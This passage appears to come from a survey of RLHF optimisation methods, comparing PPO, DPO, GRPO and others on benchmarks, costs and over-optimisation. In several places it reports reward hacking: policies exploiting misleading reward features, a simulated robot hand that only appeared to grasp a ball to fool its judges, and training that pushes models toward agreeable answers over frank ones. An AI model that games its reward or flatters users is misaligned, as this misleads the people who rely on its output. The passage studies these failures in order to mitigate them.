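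Under the linear rule, a response's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas in the KL-regularised optimum it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the linear rule can make a response at most 11 times as probable as it is under the reference, while the KL-regularised optimum can make it up to 22,000 times as probable. An overrated response that the reference produces once in a million attempts could therefore reach a probability of about 2% with the KL penalty, but only 0.001% with the linear rule.

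Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using several reference policies and a public reward model. As $n$ grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, although the reward model's scores for its chosen answers kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's scores levelled off and its accuracy held steady. It also reached a higher peak than best-of-n in some other tests, but its main advantage is that a developer can choose $n$ by budget alone. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, and a poor choice lowers quality.

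### Distrusting some updates in a policy gradient

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea during training. They ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of each advantage. The sign decides whether training makes a response more or less likely, so if the reward model's error flips it, the policy learns to write more of something bad.

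Their method, SignCert-PO, considers changes only to the reward model's last layer, which turns a list of internal features $h$ into a score. With several responses to one prompt, and the group's average reward as the baseline, the smallest change that flips the sign for response $j$ has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage and $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. A sign is fragile if the advantage is small or the response is unlike the others. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against.

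| Advantage | Distance from the group's average | $\Delta_j$ | Multiplier at $\epsilon = 0.05$ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.025 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

In the last row of this invented example, the multiplier is negative, so training lowers the probability of a response that the reward model rated above average. This is intended. The method recalculates $\epsilon$ for each batch from the spread of $\Delta_j$.

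Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model as the judge. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of Dr. GRPO and three methods designed to resist over-optimisation, one of which used several reward models. It needs neither extra reward models nor the original comparisons, so it is practical for anyone using a downloaded reward model.

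However, a sign can be robust and still wrong. If all the training comparisons favoured long answers, small changes to the last layer won't remove the preference for length, and SignCert-PO will treat it as reliable. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness. Ono and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which policies still exploited misleading features that every member of the ensemble rewarded.

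### What a better optimiser can't repair

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts RLHF's problems by stage: collecting feedback, training the reward model and optimising the policy. A new optimiser changes only the last stage, and several of the problems above start earlier.

The number of comparisons, for example, limits what any optimiser can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence, $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true rewards, then no policy can gain more than

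$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at 3.0 nats, where it is 2.5 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2 standard deviations, so 300 times as much data raises the maximum by about 70%.

Aouad and colleagues then measured the effect with real models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The predicted growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy directly. The close fit is a little surprising because the prediction assumes independent rewards, so that judging one response gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models do generalise.

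Fresh comparisons may help more than a larger number of old ones. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. With the illustrative coefficients for reinforcement learning, four rounds would more than double the gain at the peak. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together.

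Comparisons can be wrong whether or not they are fresh. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiment with flipped labels, the amount of damage depended greatly on whether DPO was offline or iterative, but neither method could recover the correct labels. People can also make the same mistake consistently. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's early work that learned to appear to grasp a ball because that was enough to convince the human judges.

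Disagreement between judges raises a different problem, since there may be no correct label to recover. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of judge behind a pooled dataset, however many pairs people label. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. The remedy is to collect these rankings and then decide whose preferences should count.

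Finally, people may prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose the reference policy writes an agreeable answer and a frank one equally often, and judges choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is only 0.41, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal KL-regularised policy writes the agreeable answer 98% of the time. PPO, RLOO and DPO all have this optimum. Best-of-4 returns the agreeable answer 94% of the time, because it uses only the order of the scores. A larger $\beta$ or a smaller $n$ would weaken the effect, but would weaken the improvements people want just as much. More comparisons from the same judges wouldn't help, because the reward model has already learned their preferences accurately.

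## How much the optimiser matters beside data, reward and cost

If the labels and the reward model limit what any optimiser can achieve, the long-debated choice between PPO, DPO and their alternatives may matter little. Researchers can test this by changing each part of the pipeline separately and scoring the resulting models on the same tests.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 2, while varying the preference data, the optimiser, the reward model and the prompts used in policy training. They tested it on eleven benchmarks in six categories (factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores to get an overall score. Before any preference training, the model's overall score was 56.8.

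| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| From the second-best to the best dataset at equal size, with DPO | 58.4 → 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | 57.7 → 58.4 |
| From a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| From about 61,000 to 260,000 comparisons for the smaller reward model | 62.2 → 61.6 |
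| Adding mathematics and coding prompts, with the larger reward model | 62.8 → 62.4 |

### Data against optimiser

The first row exaggerates the effect of data. The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between chatbots' answers, and the worse of them cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without these two, the lowest average was 56.2. The range across 14 datasets is also likely to be wider than the gap between two optimisers because there are more datasets. But replacing the best dataset with the second-best at equal size led to a drop of 2.6 points with DPO and 3.5 with PPO, while PPO never led DPO by more than 1.2 points on any dataset.

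The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored responses on several qualities. Averaging those scores, instead of using GPT-4's single overall score, raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO. Whether strong or weak models had written the responses made little difference. GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, one of the instruction-following tests, so that test may favour policies trained on GPT-4's preferences.

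PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the researchers report that the overall lead was statistically significant. Its largest average lead was in coding, at 2.9 points, but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one Chatbot Arena dataset, since it was slightly behind on average across the other four.

A lead this small is close to the variation between runs. The same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a separate test of training speed. PPO again scored higher than DPO with Llama 3 8B as the base model, 64.9 to 64.1.

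### Why a larger reward model helped so little

The larger reward model was clearly better at selecting responses. Ivison and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses on the tests that require longer answers. Selecting with the smaller model raised the average by 5.8 points over the starting policy, and selecting with the larger one raised it by 10.3. After PPO training, however, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from a five-point gain on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

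One reason is that best-of-16 succeeds if any of the 16 attempts is good and the reward model scores that attempt highest, whereas a trained policy has to produce a good answer on its first attempt. With the larger reward model, best-of-16 reached 67.0% on GSM8K and the PPO policy reached 58.0%.

The training prompts also limited what the policy could learn. When the team used GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, its best policy reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. With the smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback, these prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's, probably because that model scored answers to unfamiliar questions inaccurately. A better reward model therefore helps most when the training prompts cover the tasks it scores more accurately.

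Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation suggests another explanation. As a policy moves away from its starting point, a larger reward model's errors do less harm than a smaller one's. But these policies trained for only one pass under a KL penalty, so they may have stopped before the smaller model's errors did much damage. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the penalty, overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller reward model and much less with the larger one, which fits this explanation.

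Preference training hardly changes the scores on some tests. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about one point of each other across all 14 datasets, so no reward model could have raised that part of the average by much.

A reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. More varied training data raised the smaller reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests reward models on known preferences, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that OpenAI likewise settled on a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, although larger ones predicted held-out preferences better.

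Adding mathematics and coding prompts can also lower scores. The Tülu 2 policies lost less than one point, but the Llama 3 policy fell from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because its reasoning score collapsed. That drop is several times the gap between the PPO and DPO versions of the Llama 3 model.

### Larger gaps in later comparisons

A Princeton comparison found larger differences between optimisers. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and 7,500 prompts from real users. Their version of DPO learned from pairs of responses that the policy had written itself. They trained each model with and without reasoning before the answer. The table shows the results without reasoning, the setup closest to ordinary RLHF.

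| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

*Average scores on seven tests of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge.*

GRPO's average score was 5 to 6 points higher than DPO's, which is hard to call minor. The gap is somewhat inflated because one of the chat tests is scored from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100. The optimisers may also have used different amounts of computation. PPO and GRPO were closer, and PPO was slightly ahead on one of the four models.

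Some of the results reflect how well a particular run went. On Qwen2.5-7B without supervised fine-tuning, PPO scored 8.3, below the model's 11.9 before RL, while GRPO scored 33.5. PPO had worked well on the same model after fine-tuning, so its low score here looks more like a failed run than a general weakness.

The reward and prompts still mattered more than the optimiser on at least one test. The Llama-3.1-8B policy scored 46.7 on AlpacaEval 2 after GRPO training on chat prompts with the reward model, compared with 34.6 after DPO. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the policy only on mathematics questions with checkable answers, it scored 25.3, slightly lower than before reinforcement learning.

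*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models at up to four sizes, using shared code and data. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K questions, so the results are evidence about the losses, not about learning from human preferences.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
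| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO, a version of GRPO | 58.0 | not tested |

*Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent.*

Li estimates that model size is worth about 50 points, training online instead of offline about 9, and the choice of offline loss about 1. SimPO was the worst of these methods in the smaller model and the best in the larger one, so a ranking from small models may not hold for large ones.

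Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each, and none was significantly better. But ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and missed significance only because testing so many alternatives requires a strict threshold. The choice of loss may therefore matter more than the one-point estimate suggests.

Using the same settings for every method doesn't guarantee a fair test. Li lists a single $\beta$ of 0.1, a hundredth of the value that worked well for some of the SimPO developers' models. That setting may partly explain SimPO's poor results at 1.5 billion parameters. The scores also depend heavily on formatting. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 62.9% of the time but put it in the required format only 10.7% of the time. On the harder MATH problems, five of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models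 scored within about half a point of one another.

### What each method costs

If two optimisers produce similar policies, cost may reasonably decide between them. The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | Models needed in policy training | New responses during training | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic, reference, reward model | Yes | Preference pairs for the reward model |
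| RLOO, GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | Yes, several per prompt | Preference pairs for the reward model |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Policy; the reward model can run separately | Between rounds | Preference pairs for the reward model |
| DPO | Policy, reference | No | Preference pairs |
| KTO | Policy, reference | No | Good or bad labels |
| SimPO, ORPO | Policy | No | Preference pairs |

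DPO saves computing and engineering more than labels. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, DPO and PPO learned from exactly the same preference pairs.

The project's PPO run took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours. The project used groups of 128 or 256 chips, so the PPO run alone used either 8 or 16 times as much chip time as DPO, depending on DPO's group size.

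Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so removing the critic would have directly saved less than 5%, though it would have freed a lot of memory. Larger batches of prompts cut the run from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score by 0.6 points, nearly as much as PPO's average lead over DPO. Generating four responses per prompt recovered half of that drop but increased the time to 32 hours.

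Other projects report similar increases in computing time from generating fresh responses. The RRHF method trains a policy to give higher-ranked responses higher probability. *RRHF* (2023) reports that this took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs with responses collected beforehand, and about 30 hours with responses sampled during training. The shorter time seems to leave out the initial sampling, so the true saving may be smaller.

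A small group can still have enough compute to run PPO. The experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, ran on two GPUs at a time. PPO took 12 to 18 hours, and training the reward model took 1 to 6 hours depending on the dataset.

These times leave out failed runs and tuning. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO. For PPO, they varied the KL coefficient, the batch size, the number of responses and the number of passes. Training for more than one pass sometimes made the policy collapse. The best time to stop also depended on the test. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising through three passes, GSM8K scores peaked after one, and scores on a test of following exact instructions peaked halfway through the first.

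### What developers use

Developers' recipes show which methods have worked in finished models, but the public record is incomplete. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Rufus-Air* that even developers who release model weights usually disclose little of what another team would need to repeat the training. They name Tülu 3 as an exception.

| Model | Year | Source of preferences | Separate reward model | Optimiser used on preferences | Combined with |
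|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | Contractors | Yes | PPO | Supervised fine-tuning, pretraining text |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Human comparisons | Yes | Rejection sampling fine-tuning, then PPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Tülu 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 2023 | Language models | No | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Tülu 2 with PPO (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | GPT-4 | Yes | PPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
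| Rufus-Air (Amazon) | 2026 | Public data, no new human labels | Yes | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning and six other stages |

Other open models have also been trained with a range of methods. Bhaskar and colleagues describe Llama 3's pipeline as combining rejection sampling with repeated preference optimisation. Ivison and colleagues list Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with DPO, and cite Google's Gemma as evidence that a version of REINFORCE works well.

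None of this shows which optimisers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their current commercial models. Gemma is separate from Google's commercial Gemini models, and both InstructGPT and Anthropic's best-known RLHF study date from 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human feedback, and crowdworkers rated the resulting models substantially higher. This changed the data, and a developer could do the same with any of these optimisers.

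Preference training can be a small part of a recent pipeline. To build Rufus-Air, Amazon trained the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it.

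The last stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The base model developer's own version of GLM-4.5-Air still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. Amazon's four main conclusions concern fine-tuning data, prompt difficulty, reward reliability and training infrastructure, not the choice of optimiser. Some of them rest on experience rather than controlled tests.

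### Optimisers on checkable tasks

GRPO is popular largely because of tasks where a program can check the answer, so its popularity is not direct evidence about training on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, found that most of the recent papers use GRPO and fewer use PPO. In studies that tried both, GRPO generally needed fewer updates and PPO was more stable when rewards were noisy and delayed, but final quality was often similar.

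*AgentArk* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO using a fixed reward model that scored reasoning steps. PPO was more accurate in most settings, but by less than one point, and GRPO needed much less computation.

These tasks now take a lot of computing time. The RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. A developer that has built a system for training at this scale can reuse it for the preference stage, whether or not its optimiser is the best one for preferences.

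An optimiser's popularity is therefore weak evidence of its quality. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports choosing RLOO over the more common GRPO because RLOO was simple and a related project had used it successfully. In a small test, RLOO scored 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%, and the paper doesn't claim that RLOO is better in general. Software can also affect which model a team trains. Amazon chose GLM-4.5-Air-Base partly because it fitted the open-source tools its team already used. A group that can't afford to generate responses throughout training may choose DPO even if it expects PPO to produce a slightly better policy.
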